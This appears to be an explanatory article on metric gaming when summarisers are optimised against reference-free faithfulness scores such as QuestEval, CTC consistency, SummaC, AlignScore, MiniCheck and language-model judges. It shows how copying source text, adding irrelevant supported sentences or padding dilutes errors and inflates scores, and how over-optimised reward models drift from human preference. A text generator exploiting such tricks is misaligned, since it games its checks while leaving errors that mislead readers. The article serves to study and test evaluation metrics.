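# Metric gaming when text generators are optimised against reference-free faithfulness scores

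## Faithfulness scores and what happens when they become targets

A reference-free faithfulness score automatically rates how far a source document supports a text written from it, such as a summary of a news article or an answer composed from retrieved passages. It needs only the source and the text, so nobody has to write a model answer first. For example, QuestEval generates questions and compares the answers found in the source with those found in the summary, while CTC consistency estimates word by word how well the source supports the summary. Researchers designed such scores to evaluate text generators. Because the scores are easy to compute, developers also use them to improve generators, either by producing several candidate texts and keeping the one that scores highest or by training a model towards outputs that score well.

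When a generator is optimised against a faithfulness score, the score often rises more than the quality it stands for. Metric gaming is a rise in the score that comes from features the score rewards but the intended quality does not require. The term does not imply intent. For example, a generator that copies sentences from its source tends to score well on faithfulness whether or not those sentences matter to a reader, and optimising for the score alone does not steer the generator away from copying.

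### One source and three summaries

Take an invented news item of four sentences:

> Marlow Bay council voted on Tuesday to shut the Harbour Street bridge for nine months. Engineers had found cracks in two of its supports in March. Buses will take a detour along Mill Lane. The bridge opened in 1962 and carries a plaque with the name of its architect.

Suppose the newspaper's editor wrote this summary: "The Harbour Street bridge will close for nine months at a cost of £4 million." The cost isn't in the article, but the editor knew it from the council's budget. Three systems then summarise the same article.

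| | Summary | Source supports all of it? | Contains the main news? | Word pairs shared with the editor's version (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks | Marlow Bay will shut the Harbour Street bridge for nine months after engineers found cracks in two of its supports. | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Cost | Marlow Bay will shut the Harbour Street bridge for nine months at a cost of £4 million. | No | Yes | 11 |
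| Plaque | The bridge opened in 1962 and carries a plaque with the name of its architect. | Yes | No | 0 |

Faithfulness, which many papers call factual consistency, means that the source supports everything a text states. The cracks summary and the plaque summary are faithful. The cost summary is unfaithful even though its £4 million figure is true, because a system that saw only the article had to invent it. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction between consistency with the input and correctness about the world.

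In real data too, a statement can be true but unfaithful to its source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss an article about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London. One system's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, although the article gives no year. They call such an addition an extrinsic hallucination, while an intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something the source does contain. They accept true additions that make a summary better, but more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their data were false.

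Relevance is how much of the source's important information a text contains, and the plaque summary fails on it. The three do not differ in fluency, which is how well a text reads. Human evaluations often rate these qualities separately. For instance, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate summaries for coverage of the important information, accuracy to the post, coherence and overall quality.

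The last column of the table shows n-gram overlap, the share of word sequences (here pairs of adjacent words) that a text has in common with a human-written reference. The cost summary has by far the highest overlap because its invented figure matches the editor's. The cracks summary has less overlap because it uses only information from the article.

### Scoring with and without a reference

ROUGE, short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, is the standard measure of n-gram overlap. Lin (2004) introduced it to compare a summary with "ideal" summaries written by people. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Papers usually report all three on a scale from 0 to 100.

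ROUGE is a reference-based score, so it can't be computed without a human-written model answer. According to Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, references cost money, one is rarely enough because many different texts can express the same information equally well, and a poor reference gives a poor evaluation. A reference-free score takes the output and its context, which for a summary is the source document, and returns a number or a ranking. To test whether source and output correspond, developers mostly use question answering or natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

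Faithfulness is unusually well suited to reference-free scoring because it is a relation between a text and its source. References can also mislead. Maynez and colleagues had trained annotators check summaries of 500 BBC articles, with three annotators per summary. In 76.9% of the human-written references, all three marked at least one word as unsupported by the article. The best of the four systems in the study did slightly better, at 73.1%. Scoring faithfulness by closeness to such references therefore partly measures the wrong thing. Accordingly, ROUGE-1 had a rank correlation of only 0.197 with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness, against 0.431 for a model that estimated whether the article entailed the summary. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise reports that a summary full of hallucinated content can reach a high ROUGE score.

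A reference-free score can still be a poor one. In the same comparison by Maynez and colleagues, a question-answering check had a correlation of only 0.044 with faithfulness, partly because errors in generating the questions and in answering them compounded. Ito and colleagues also point out that a check on correspondence with the source is hard to apply to wordiness, repetition, incoherence or clumsy prose. Maynez and colleagues warned that an entailment score "can easily be gamed", since a document always entails its own first sentence, and they advised pairing it with a reference-based measure such as ROUGE. That advice is sensible but awkward, because they had just found problems in the references.

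### CNN/DailyMail and XSum

Much of the evidence on optimising summaries comes from two news datasets, and a result from one does not necessarily hold for the other.

CNN/DailyMail pairs articles from the two outlets with the bullet points that the outlets displayed beside them. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, describe 287,226 training pairs, with articles of 781 tokens (words or punctuation marks) on average and summaries of 56 tokens. XSum, which Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) built for *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, holds 226,711 BBC articles. Its summary is the single introductory sentence that stood at the top of each article, cut off from the rest. Narayan and colleagues compared the collections, treating CNN and the Daily Mail separately:

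| | CNN | Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average article length (words) | 761 | 653 | 431 |
| Average summary length (words) | 46 | 55 | 23 |
| Average summary length (sentences) | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1 |
| Summary word pairs that do not occur in the article | 54% | 54% | 83% |
| ROUGE-1 from copying the article's opening | 29.2 | 40.7 | 16.3 |

The bottom row matters most for gaming. On CNN/DailyMail, copying scores well even on ROUGE, the reference-based measure. See and colleagues found that the first three sentences of the article scored 40.34 on ROUGE-1, while their best model, which could write new phrases, scored 39.53. Stiennon and colleagues found that their raters even preferred those three sentences to the official references. So a system that drifts towards copying on CNN/DailyMail can gain faithfulness with little or no loss of ROUGE, and the drift is easy to miss. On XSum,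 the same drift lowers ROUGE immediately.

XSum has the opposite problem. Its introductory sentence often contains a first name, date or place that the body of the article does not repeat, so removing the sentence leaves those details unsupported. This accounts for the 76.9%. A model trained on XSum learns to invent such details, producing many errors that optimising for a faithfulness score can remove. Both collections are old but still in use. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large language models, includes one faithfulness test built from each and describes surface overlap as a weaker cue on the XSum test.

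### How evaluation metrics became training rewards

Developers usually train a text generator to predict the next word of human-written text, then judge it by a score on whole outputs. Reinforcement learning offered a way to train on that score directly. The model writes a complete summary, the score serves as a reward, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces the work that followed, beginning with rewards that measured overlap.

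Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used ROUGE-L as the reward on CNN/DailyMail. Training on the reward alone raised ROUGE-L from 35.49 to 39.08, but in human ratings of summaries of 100 articles, on a scale of 1 to 10, readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18 and relevance from 7.14 to 6.32. One summary of a motor-racing report ended with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." Its ROUGE-1 was 50.00, against 41.58 for the more readable summary from ordinary training. Mixing the reward with ordinary next-word training raised ROUGE-L less, to 36.90, but brought readability to 7.04 and relevance to 7.45, both above the starting model's scores.

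Learned scores came next. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2018) combined ROUGE with one reward for important words and another for entailment, and human raters preferred the resulting model to that of See and colleagues for both relevance and readability. Maynez and colleagues later objected that work with such rewards had not tested whether the summaries became more faithful. Gehrmann credits scores that compare meanings with markedly reducing gaming, because a list of the right words without fluent context no longer scored well.

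Developers now optimise text generators against reward models, which are trained to predict which of two outputs people prefer. Stiennon and colleagues popularised this approach for text, using 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Other researchers have since replaced some of the human judgements with judgements by language models, and developers have added rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria that a model checks one at a time. Rubrics bring the practice back towards specialised metrics, which supports Gehrmann's main contention that metrics and reward models are both classifiers that score how good a text is, and that both suffer from spurious correlations. Yet the two research communities rarely cite each other's work, with citations between the fields making up less than 10% of the total in Gehrmann's count.

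A language model that does well on other tasks may still judge faithfulness less reliably than a dedicated metric. Gehrmann prompted several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge whether articles supported their summaries, and compared their verdicts with human ones on 7,793 examples. A dedicated metric trained on similar data agreed with people better than any of the models did. Stronger models have appeared since, so the ranking may have changed.

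### Goodhart's law and three outcomes

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The law doesn't specify how much reliability is lost, which depends on where the score's errors lie and how strongly the score is optimised. The *target score* is the score being optimised, and an *off-target measure* is any other measure of the same outputs, including human judgement. *Transfer* is the change in an off-target measure that accompanies a gain on the target score.

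When the target score rises, other measures can rise, stay flat or fall. Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) found all three outcomes in one experiment on CNN/DailyMail, reported in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*. With ROUGE-L as the reward, ROUGE-L rose from 37.44 to 41.60, but human ratings of readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14 and relevance fell from 5.82 to 5.48. They also trained a model on a weighted sum of ROUGE-L and two reference-free scores, which measure how well a summary answers questions drawn from the article. All three scores in that reward rose a little, relevance rose to 6.21, and readability barely changed, at 6.96. The human ratings cover only 50 articles with three raters each, but the fall in readability is far too large to be noise.

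The outcome therefore depends on which two measures are compared, and the meaning of a fall depends on which off-target measure is used. Maynez and colleagues took four systems' summaries of each XSum article and kept the one with the highest entailment score. The share that annotators had judged faithful rose from 26.9% (the best single system) to 31.5%, while ROUGE-1 dropped from 38.42 to 35.93. That drop is weak evidence of gaming. Three of the four systems had much lower ROUGE to begin with, so choosing their summaries was bound to reduce overlap with the references, and some of the lost overlap may have been with details that the articles never supported. A gain on a second measure can be just as ambiguous, since the plaque summary would also do well on another reference-free faithfulness score.

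The outcome can also depend on the amount of optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisers against one reward model, letting each move a different distance from the starting model, and asked people to compare the results with the reference summaries. The summaries improved with light optimisation but got worse with more, even as the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Someone who had tested only the lightly optimised summarisers would have concluded that raising the reward improves the summaries.

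## How QuestEval, CTC consistency and entailment checkers compute a score

Reference-free faithfulness scores break a text into pieces, estimate how well the source supports each piece, and combine the estimates into one number. The pieces are questions and answers in QuestEval, words in CTC consistency, and sentences in most entailment checkers. The combining step matters as much as the estimates because it determines which changes to a text raise the score.

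### QuestEval

*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) combines two earlier kinds of question-based score. One kind generates questions from the source and checks whether the summary answers them, as the scores in *Answers Unite!* did. The other generates questions from the summary and looks for the answers in the source. QuestEval uses one model to write the questions and another to answer them. Both are versions of T5, a pretrained language model, further trained on human-written questions about short passages.

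The precision half measures faithfulness:

1. The program lists the names and nouns in the summary and treats each as an answer.
2. The first model writes a question for each answer.
3. The second model tries each question on the summary itself, and the program drops the question if the expected answer does not come back.
4. The second model answers the remaining questions from the source, and the program compares each answer with the one from the summary.

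The comparison uses F1, a measure of shared words that is 1 for identical answers and 0 for answers with no word in common. For "nine months" and "for nine months" it is 0.8. With n questions from the summary:

> Precision = (1/n) × Σ F1(answer from the source, answer from the summary)

In the invented bridge story, the cost summary might produce four questions: who will shut the bridge, which bridge will shut, for how long, and at what cost. The source contains matching answers to the first three but no answer to the last, so precision is 0.75.

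Every answer is a name or a noun, so a wrong verb in the summary ends up in the wording of a question. Suppose the source says engineers found the cracks in March, but the summary says they repaired them in March. The question "When did engineers repair the cracks?" has no answer in the source, but the answering model may still return "March", which matches the summary's answer. The model's training data included unanswerable questions written to look answerable, which should make this mistake rarer but doesn't rule it out.

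The recall half measures how much of the source the summary covers. Each question from the source has a weight w, and u is the probability that the answering model gives to "unanswerable" when it reads the summary:

> Recall = Σ w × (1 − u) / Σ w

Scialom and colleagues left F1 out of the recall half because a summary can word an answer differently from its source. "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" mean the same thing, but the F1 between them is 0. The drawback is that a wrong answer counts as coverage. A summary that wrongly said the bridge would be shut for six months would still answer the question of how long it will be shut, and only the precision half could penalise the error.

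A third model, the question weighter, supplies w. Scialom and colleagues trained it on existing summarisation data, labelling a source question as important if the human-written summary answered it. QuestEval needs no reference when it scores a text, but w reflects what the editors of one dataset tended to include. The weighter picked out useful questions on CNN/DailyMail, where the share of questions that were important and answered correlated at 0.376 with human ratings of relevance, compared with −0.057 for questions that were answered but unimportant.

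The final score is the harmonic mean of the two halves:

> QuestEval = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall)

With invented but plausible values, the three bridge summaries would score as follows:

| Summary | Precision | Recall | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Cost | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Plaque | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The unfaithful cost summary scores higher than the faithful plaque summary, which is reasonable for a measure of overall content but not for one of faithfulness. Removing the £4 million from the cost summary would raise its precision to 1 and its score to 0.67, while leaving the error in and raising recall to 0.75 would raise the score to 0.75. The harmonic mean responds most to the smaller of its two inputs, which is usually recall for a short summary of a long article. Optimising QuestEval can therefore reward coverage more than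 faithfulness.

QuestEval scores reported in two papers may have been computed differently. *Data-QuestEval* (2021), a version for texts written from tables, replaced F1 with BERTScore, which compares the answers' representations inside a language model. This helps when a table entry "France" becomes "French" in a sentence. *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) examines a comparison model trained on 40,000 human ratings of how similar two answers are. The released QuestEval package combines answerability, BERTScore and F1, and its documentation warns that the weighter no longer receives correctly formatted input. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) switched the weighter off because it lowered accuracy on their validation data. The package prints a version string that records the models and comparison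 methods, and anyone reporting a gain on QuestEval should include it.

QuestEval is also slow, because every name and noun can require a round of question writing and several rounds of answering. The original experiments kept up to 20 versions of each question, and computing time grows in proportion to that number. Scialom and colleagues recommended keeping one version, because this reduced the average correlation with human ratings only from 0.356 to 0.344.

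### CTC consistency and CTC relevance

CTC stands for compression, transduction and creation, the three classes into which Deng, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Compression, Transduction, and Creation*, sorted text-generation tasks. Summarisation is compression. Both CTC scores for summaries start from an alignment vector, which holds one number for each of the N tokens in a text a:

> align(a → b) = (α₁, α₂, …, α_N)

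Each α lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the confidence that text b supports that token. The direction matters. The vector from summary to source has an entry for every token in the summary, but source content that the summary omits has no entry at all. CTC consistency is the average of this vector:

> Consistency = mean(align(summary → source))

Deng and colleagues tried three ways of estimating alignment. Embedding matching compares each token's representation with the most similar one in the other text. A token classifier estimates the probability that each token is supported and uses it as α. A regression model predicts the average alignment directly, so it can't show which token caused a low score.

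The classifier needs examples of supported and unsupported tokens, which Deng and colleagues produced without annotators. They extracted sentences from an article, paraphrased them, deleted some phrases and had BART, another pretrained language model, fill the gaps without seeing the article. They labelled the filled-in words as unsupported and the rest as supported. Starting from human-written references instead lowered the score's correlation with human judgement on XSum from 0.322 to 0.282, as one would expect from references that contain so many unsupported details. Because the classifier learned to recognise support from paraphrased source sentences, text that stays close to the source is the safest kind of output under such a score.

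CTC relevance multiplies consistency by a second average:

> Relevance = mean(align(summary → source)) × mean(align(reference → summary))

The second factor estimates how much of a human-written reference the summary covers, so CTC relevance, unlike CTC consistency, needs a reference. Pernes, Mendes and Martins (2022), in *Improving abstractive summarization with energy-based re-ranking*, worked around this requirement by training a model to imitate CTC relevance rankings.

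CTC relevance is consistency multiplied by coverage of the reference, so the two scores don't provide independent evidence. If optimisation raises a summary's consistency from 0.80 to 0.90 while its coverage stays at 0.50, relevance rises from 0.40 to 0.45, even though the summary contains no more of the important information. Dividing each summary's relevance by its consistency gives its coverage, which is worth checking after optimising consistency.

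With the token classifier, the product of reference coverage and consistency had a correlation of 0.442 with human ratings of relevance, compared with 0.418 for coverage alone and 0.283 for consistency alone. The product therefore makes sense for comparing finished systems, but it is a poor off-target measure for a system optimised for consistency.

### How averaging dilutes an error

In an example summary of eight tokens, seven have an alignment score of 0.98 with the source, and the eighth, a wrong name, scores 0.20. The mean is (7 × 0.98 + 0.20) / 8 = 0.8825. Adding eight tokens copied from the source, each scoring 0.98, raises the mean to 0.931, although the wrong name is still there.

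If this wrong name is the only error in a summary of n tokens, the mean score is 0.98 − 0.78/n, so a 78-token summary scores 0.97. Deleting the name would raise the score to 0.98. Doubling the summary's length with copied words would raise it half as much, but the wrong name could still mislead readers.

An example from Deng and colleagues has the same problem. BART summarised a BBC article about the actor inside Darth Vader's costume and placed the event in his honour at the London Film Festival, a festival the article does not mention. Human annotators gave the summary 0 for consistency. The token classifier detected the error, scoring the four words that name the festival between 0.47 and 0.63, but most of the other words scored far higher, so the average over all 21 words is about 0.84. A text consisting only of the word "the" fifteen times averages about 0.57.

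Taking the lowest token score instead of the mean would prevent this dilution, but it would also let a single misjudged token decide the result. A sound summary with one unusual word could then score below a worse summary.

The same dilution occurs in QuestEval. If the cost summary gained four more questions with matching answers, its precision would rise from 0.75 to 0.875. Copying sentences from the source would supply such questions and might also raise recall.

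### Sentence checkers

A checker returns the probability that a source supports a given sentence. Most build on natural language inference. They differ mainly in how much of the source the model reads at once and in its training data.

FactCC compares each summary sentence with the whole document. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained it on sentences from news articles. They used unchanged sentences and paraphrases as consistent examples, and created inconsistent ones by swapping names, numbers or pronouns, or by adding or removing a negation. This trains the model to detect a changed figure, but it also presents sentences copied verbatim from the source as clear examples of consistency. The artificial errors may also differ from those that summarisers make.

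SummaC works with pairs of single sentences. An inference model estimates how strongly each source sentence entails each summary sentence. For every summary sentence, SummaC keeps the highest estimate, and then it averages:

> SummaC = mean over summary sentences of (max over source sentences of P(entailment))

Laban and colleagues illustrate this with a three-sentence summary whose sentences have best-match scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The third sentence has no support in the source, and the summary scores 0.67, the average of the three. Deleting that sentence raises the score to 0.985. Keeping it and adding a sentence copied from the source, which scores 1.00, would raise the average to 0.75 and leave the error in place. Splitting the texts is still an improvement, because when the researchers gave the same inference model the whole document and summary at once, it returned an entailment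 probability of 0.91 and missed the error.

Splitting can lower the scores of summaries that combine information from several source sentences. The cracks summary draws the closure from the article's first sentence and the engineers' findings from its second. Neither sentence entails the whole summary, so SummaC could give it a lower score. The plaque summary copies one source sentence exactly and would score close to 1. Laban and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also tested two-sentence source blocks, which did about as well overall. A second version of SummaC passes all the source sentences' estimates through a small trained layer instead of using only the highest, but it still averages over the summary's sentences.

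*Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) reports that AlignScore splits the source into larger chunks, of about 350 tokens, and the summary into sentences. It then takes the highest chunk score for each sentence and averages these scores. The larger chunks make the model more likely to find all the support for a fused sentence, if that support lies within one chunk. AlignScore was trained on seven kinds of task, including question answering and paraphrase detection.

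*MiniCheck* (2024) trains small models to check sentences that contain several facts, comparing every part of a sentence with several parts of a source. Some of the training data came from GPT-4, which wrote documents where each fact in a claim depends on two sentences together. Leaving out one of the two removes the support for that fact but changes little else in the document. A second method removed sentences one at a time from human-written documents. The training set combines the 14,000 examples from these two methods with 21,000 from an existing inference dataset.

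When there are several documents, as with an answer written from retrieved passages, *MiniCheck* counts a sentence as supported if at least one document supports it. It checks one sentence at a time, so users must choose how to combine the results into a score for a whole text. The share of supported sentences is an obvious choice, but supported sentences can then dilute unsupported ones, as happens with an average over tokens.

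In the *MiniCheck* experiments, splitting each sentence into facts and checking them individually changed GPT-4's accuracy by only 0.3 points, lowered that of the largest MiniCheck model by 1.4 points, and made checking two to four times as expensive.

### Language models as judges

A developer can also give a general-purpose language model the source and the summary and ask it for a rating. This score has no fixed formula because it depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. The method is more flexible than the other scores because the developer can ask about a single serious error or about omissions.

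The main new risk is that the judge may rely on world knowledge instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, using factual claims from Wikipedia and documents altered to contradict them. When the documents agreed with established facts, the judge rated an unsupported claim above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. When the documents contradicted those facts, so that the unsupported claim was the true one, the rate rose to 3.1%. That is still low, but the added errors favour true claims that the source doesn't support. A judge with the relevant world knowledge might similarly accept the £4 million in the cost summary, even though the article never mentions it.

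### Agreement with human judgement

The QuestEval and CTC papers both evaluated their scores on SummEval, a collection of 1,600 CNN/DailyMail summaries from 16 systems with expert ratings, and on fewer than 240 rated summaries from XSum. These are the correlations between the scores and the human ratings of individual summaries:

| Score | Faithfulness, CNN/DailyMail | Faithfulness, XSum | Relevance, CNN/DailyMail |
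|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (11 references; 1 for XSum) | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.356 |
| FactCC | 0.326 | 0.297 | 0.201 |
| QuestEval, precision only | 0.465 | 0.327 | 0.222 |
| QuestEval, recall only | 0.305 | 0.139 | 0.376 |
| QuestEval, both halves | 0.420 | 0.290 | 0.392 |
| CTC consistency (token classifier) | 0.524 | 0.322 | 0.283 |
| CTC relevance (token classifier, 11 references) | – | – | 0.442 |

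Adding the recall half makes QuestEval a better measure of relevance but a worse measure of faithfulness. The precision half is therefore the better choice for optimising faithfulness alone, and anyone interpreting a gain on the combined score needs to see both halves separately. FactCC, QuestEval precision and CTC consistency are too close together on XSum to rank with so few summaries.

The highest correlation with faithfulness in the table, 0.524, corresponds to only about 27% of the variation in human ratings. Deng and colleagues found a much higher correlation, 0.915, when they averaged over each system's summaries and compared the 16 systems. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual scores. A developer who uses the score to choose between candidate summaries of one article is comparing individual scores, so the lower correlation is the relevant one.

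Later comparisons of checkers mostly use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported texts that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported texts that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. FactCC reached 74% on its own test set in 2019, against 52% for a similar model trained on ordinary inference data. Laban and colleagues combined six sets of news summaries into a larger benchmark in 2021. *MiniCheck* introduced another larger benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, in 2024. It mixes summaries with answers from retrieved passages and other texts, most of them written by language models.

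| Checker | News summaries, 2021 | LLM-AggreFact, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 62.8% | – |
| QuestEval | 69.4% | – |
| SummaC, highest estimate then mean | 72.1% | 67.9% |
| SummaC, trained layer | 74.4% | 62.1% |
| AlignScore | – | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck, largest model | – | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 as judge | – | 75.3% |

The columns are not directly comparable, partly because Laban and colleagues tuned a threshold for each dataset while *MiniCheck* used a fixed one. Still, the trained version of SummaC was the best checker on the older benchmark but clearly trailed the simpler version on the newer one. Accuracy also varies widely between kinds of text, which the averages don't show. On CNN/DailyMail summaries within LLM-AggreFact, AlignScore scored only 52.4%, hardly better than guessing, while the largest MiniCheck model scored 69.9%. On expert questions answered from retrieved material, no system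 exceeded 60%. Before optimising against a checker, a developer needs to know its accuracy on the kind of text the generator will produce.

GPT-4 is an old model by now, but Gehrmann's comparison with newer ones also favoured a dedicated metric.

Some of these scores' agreement with human verdicts comes from surface features. Ramprasad and Wallace trained a simple classifier to predict human verdicts from features such as word overlap. All six scores they tested, including QuestEval, SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a prompted judge, were less accurate on summaries where the classifier was confidently wrong. Accuracy fell most sharply for QuestEval and SummaC. In ordinary summaries, claims that share more words with the source are usually better supported by it, but optimisation can increase overlap without removing errors.

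### Speed and use as rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every text the model produces during training, so speed limits the choice of metric. On one GPU, Laban and colleagues measured 13,900 documents per minute for FactCC, about 430 for SummaC and 22.7 for QuestEval. At those speeds, scoring 100,000 summaries would take about seven minutes with FactCC, four hours with SummaC and three days with QuestEval. Pernes and colleagues found that QuestEval took about 63 times as long as CTC consistency. Faster hardware shortens all of these times, but the relative differences remain.

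Small checkers are also much cheaper to run than prompted models. Checking the 13,000 examples in LLM-AggreFact cost $0.24 with the largest MiniCheck model and $107 with GPT-4 at 2024 prices. Even so, developers were using language-model judgements as rewards by 2025, as Gehrmann describes. For long answers, a developer can use a sentence checker as a cheaper reward by scoring the share of sentences that the source supports. QuestEval and CTC consistency can also serve as rewards in principle, but QuestEval is slow, so it is better suited to choosing among a few finished summaries.

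### What each score misses

The table below describes each score working as designed, with no mistakes by the underlying models. "Triviality" means supported content that doesn't matter to the reader, and "copying" means that rewording the source doesn't raise the score.

| Score | Omission | Triviality | Copying | One serious error among many sound words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval, precision | Missed | Missed | Missed | Diluted by other questions |
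| QuestEval, recall | Detected for the questions it asks | No penalty; low weights limit the credit | Missed | Missed if the summary gives any answer |
| CTC consistency | Missed | Missed | Missed | Diluted by other tokens |
| CTC relevance | Detected if the reference contains the content | No penalty for adding it | Missed | Diluted by other tokens |
| FactCC and MiniCheck, share of supported sentences | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected in its sentence, then diluted by others |
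| SummaC and AlignScore | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected in its sentence, then diluted by others |
| Language model asked only about faithfulness | Missed | Missed | Missed | Depends on the prompt |

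## Testing a score before optimising against it

A faithfulness score's agreement with human ratings is measured on texts that were not optimised against it. Optimisation usually pushes texts towards whatever features raise the score most easily, and the agreement may no longer hold. A developer can look for those features before training. The tests below need a sample of sources with generated texts, human verdicts on a few hundred of those texts, and corrected versions of some of the faulty ones.

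### Comparing the score with word overlap and length

The easiest test is to compute a few crude features of each text, such as its length and how many words it shares with the source, and check how well they predict human judgements of faithfulness. A faithfulness score that predicts those judgements no better than these features do may be measuring little more than the features themselves.

*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) ran this comparison on two entailment checkers, FactCC and DAE. DAE checks whether the source supports each grammatical link between words in the summary. The crude features were coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that also occur in the article, and density, the average length of the passages the summary copies. On the SummEval collection of CNN/DailyMail summaries, density correlated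 with human ratings of faithfulness as well as DAE did and significantly better than FactCC did. But density can't distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much.

Some correlation with density is legitimate because copied text is usually faithful. The human ratings correlated with density at about 0.4, so a score that measured only faithfulness should have a similar correlation. FactCC and DAE correlated more strongly with density (0.59 and 0.76) than with the human ratings (0.36 and 0.38).

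Durmus and colleagues then used each measure to decide which of two summarisation systems was more faithful. They looked separately at systems that copied relatively little but averaged above 4.5 out of 5 in faithfulness ratings. This group included the best abstractive systems of the time.

| Measure | Correct decisions, all pairs of systems | Correct decisions, pairs within the low-copying, faithful group |
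|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC data, newer model | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| FactCC data, newer model, trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Both published checkers did worse within the group than guessing, which would be right about half the time. The exact percentages are based on few pairs because the group contains only some of the 16 systems. Still, this result is expected if the scores mostly track copying, since the systems in the group copy similar amounts.

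The last row of the table shows a possible remedy. Durmus and colleagues trained a checker on FactCC's artificial examples while a second component learned to predict density from the checker's internal representation. They reversed the training signal from that component, so the checker learned representations from which density was hard to predict. The correlation between the checker's scores and density fell to 0.28. The same model without the second component was right in only 27.7% of the difficult pairs, so the improvement came from the training method rather than the newer model.

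Length needs the same check. For chatbot replies, Durmus and colleagues found that USL-H, a learned quality score, correlated 0.496 with human ratings on one dataset and 0.506 with reply length. They also tested two learned scores on whether a Wikipedia passage supported a reply, a task close to checking an answer written from retrieved passages. Coverage and density both predicted the human verdicts better than either learned score.

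A score that fails this test will probably favour copying once someone optimises against it. It will also be least reliable for comparing good summaries that reword the source, which developers usually want.

With enough human verdicts, a developer can also measure the score's accuracy separately on summaries where crude features are misleading. Ramprasad and Wallace identified such summaries with their simple classifier, which used word overlap, shared names, similarity of meaning, the proportion of new words and sentences, and the degree of compression. They called a summary hard if the classifier misclassified it and that prediction was not among the least confident fifth.

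### Comparing real corrections with harmless edits

A useful score should rise when someone corrects an error and stay nearly constant when someone merely rewords a sentence. Testing this requires pairs of texts that differ in only one respect.

Ramprasad and Wallace took their pairs from GenAudit, a dataset in which people had marked unfaithful summaries and corrected them with as few changes as possible. They then had GPT-4 edit summaries in ways that should not affect faithfulness: shuffling sentences, paraphrasing, simplifying, shortening, replacing words with synonyms, using a less varied vocabulary, and adding negations that kept the meaning. In another edit, GPT-4 added an irrelevant sentence from the source.

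QuestEval scores did not rise meaningfully when people corrected the errors, and neither did scores from SummaC-Conv, the version of SummaC with a small trained layer. QuestEval's result is probably due to dilution and to the recall half of its score, which ignores wrong answers.

AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval, a model that rates texts by answering yes-or-no questions about them, did respond to corrections. But adding an irrelevant sentence from the source to a faulty summary often raised their scores at least as much as correcting it. The added sentence also raised SummaC-Conv scores. UniEval and MiniCheck also penalised harmless negations. In the bridge story, such an edit would change "the bridge will stay shut for nine months" to "the bridge will not reopen for nine months".

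GPT-4o-mini, which Ramprasad and Wallace prompted to act as a judge, did best. It consistently scored the corrected versions higher, and its scores changed little after the harmless edits, apart from some sensitivity to negation. A small drop after an edit is weak evidence against a score, because GPT-4 may have introduced a few real errors while rewording and the researchers only spot-checked its edits. A rise after an irrelevant sentence is added is stronger evidence, because the original error is still there.

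Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, repeated the harmless edits on summaries of science-fiction stories and court judgments and on answers drawn from several computer science papers. Scores from a newer and larger MiniCheck model, with 7 billion parameters, changed very little except after harmless negations, especially in the legal texts. AlignScore and the untrained version of SummaC were the least reliable overall. AlignScore gave much lower scores when the researchers paraphrased or compressed legal summaries. The experiment measures stability, not accuracy, because the researchers had no human verdicts on these long texts. A score that never changed would pass, so the test with real corrections is also needed.

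For long sources, the amount of source text retrieved for each comparison also needs to be set in advance. Mujahid and colleagues retrieved the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence and scored the summary sentence against them. When they added two neighbouring sentences on either side of each retrieved sentence, AlignScore's average for the same legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64, and MiniCheck's rose from 0.47 to 0.60. Changing the retrieval window between two measurements can therefore raise the score substantially even if the output stays the same.

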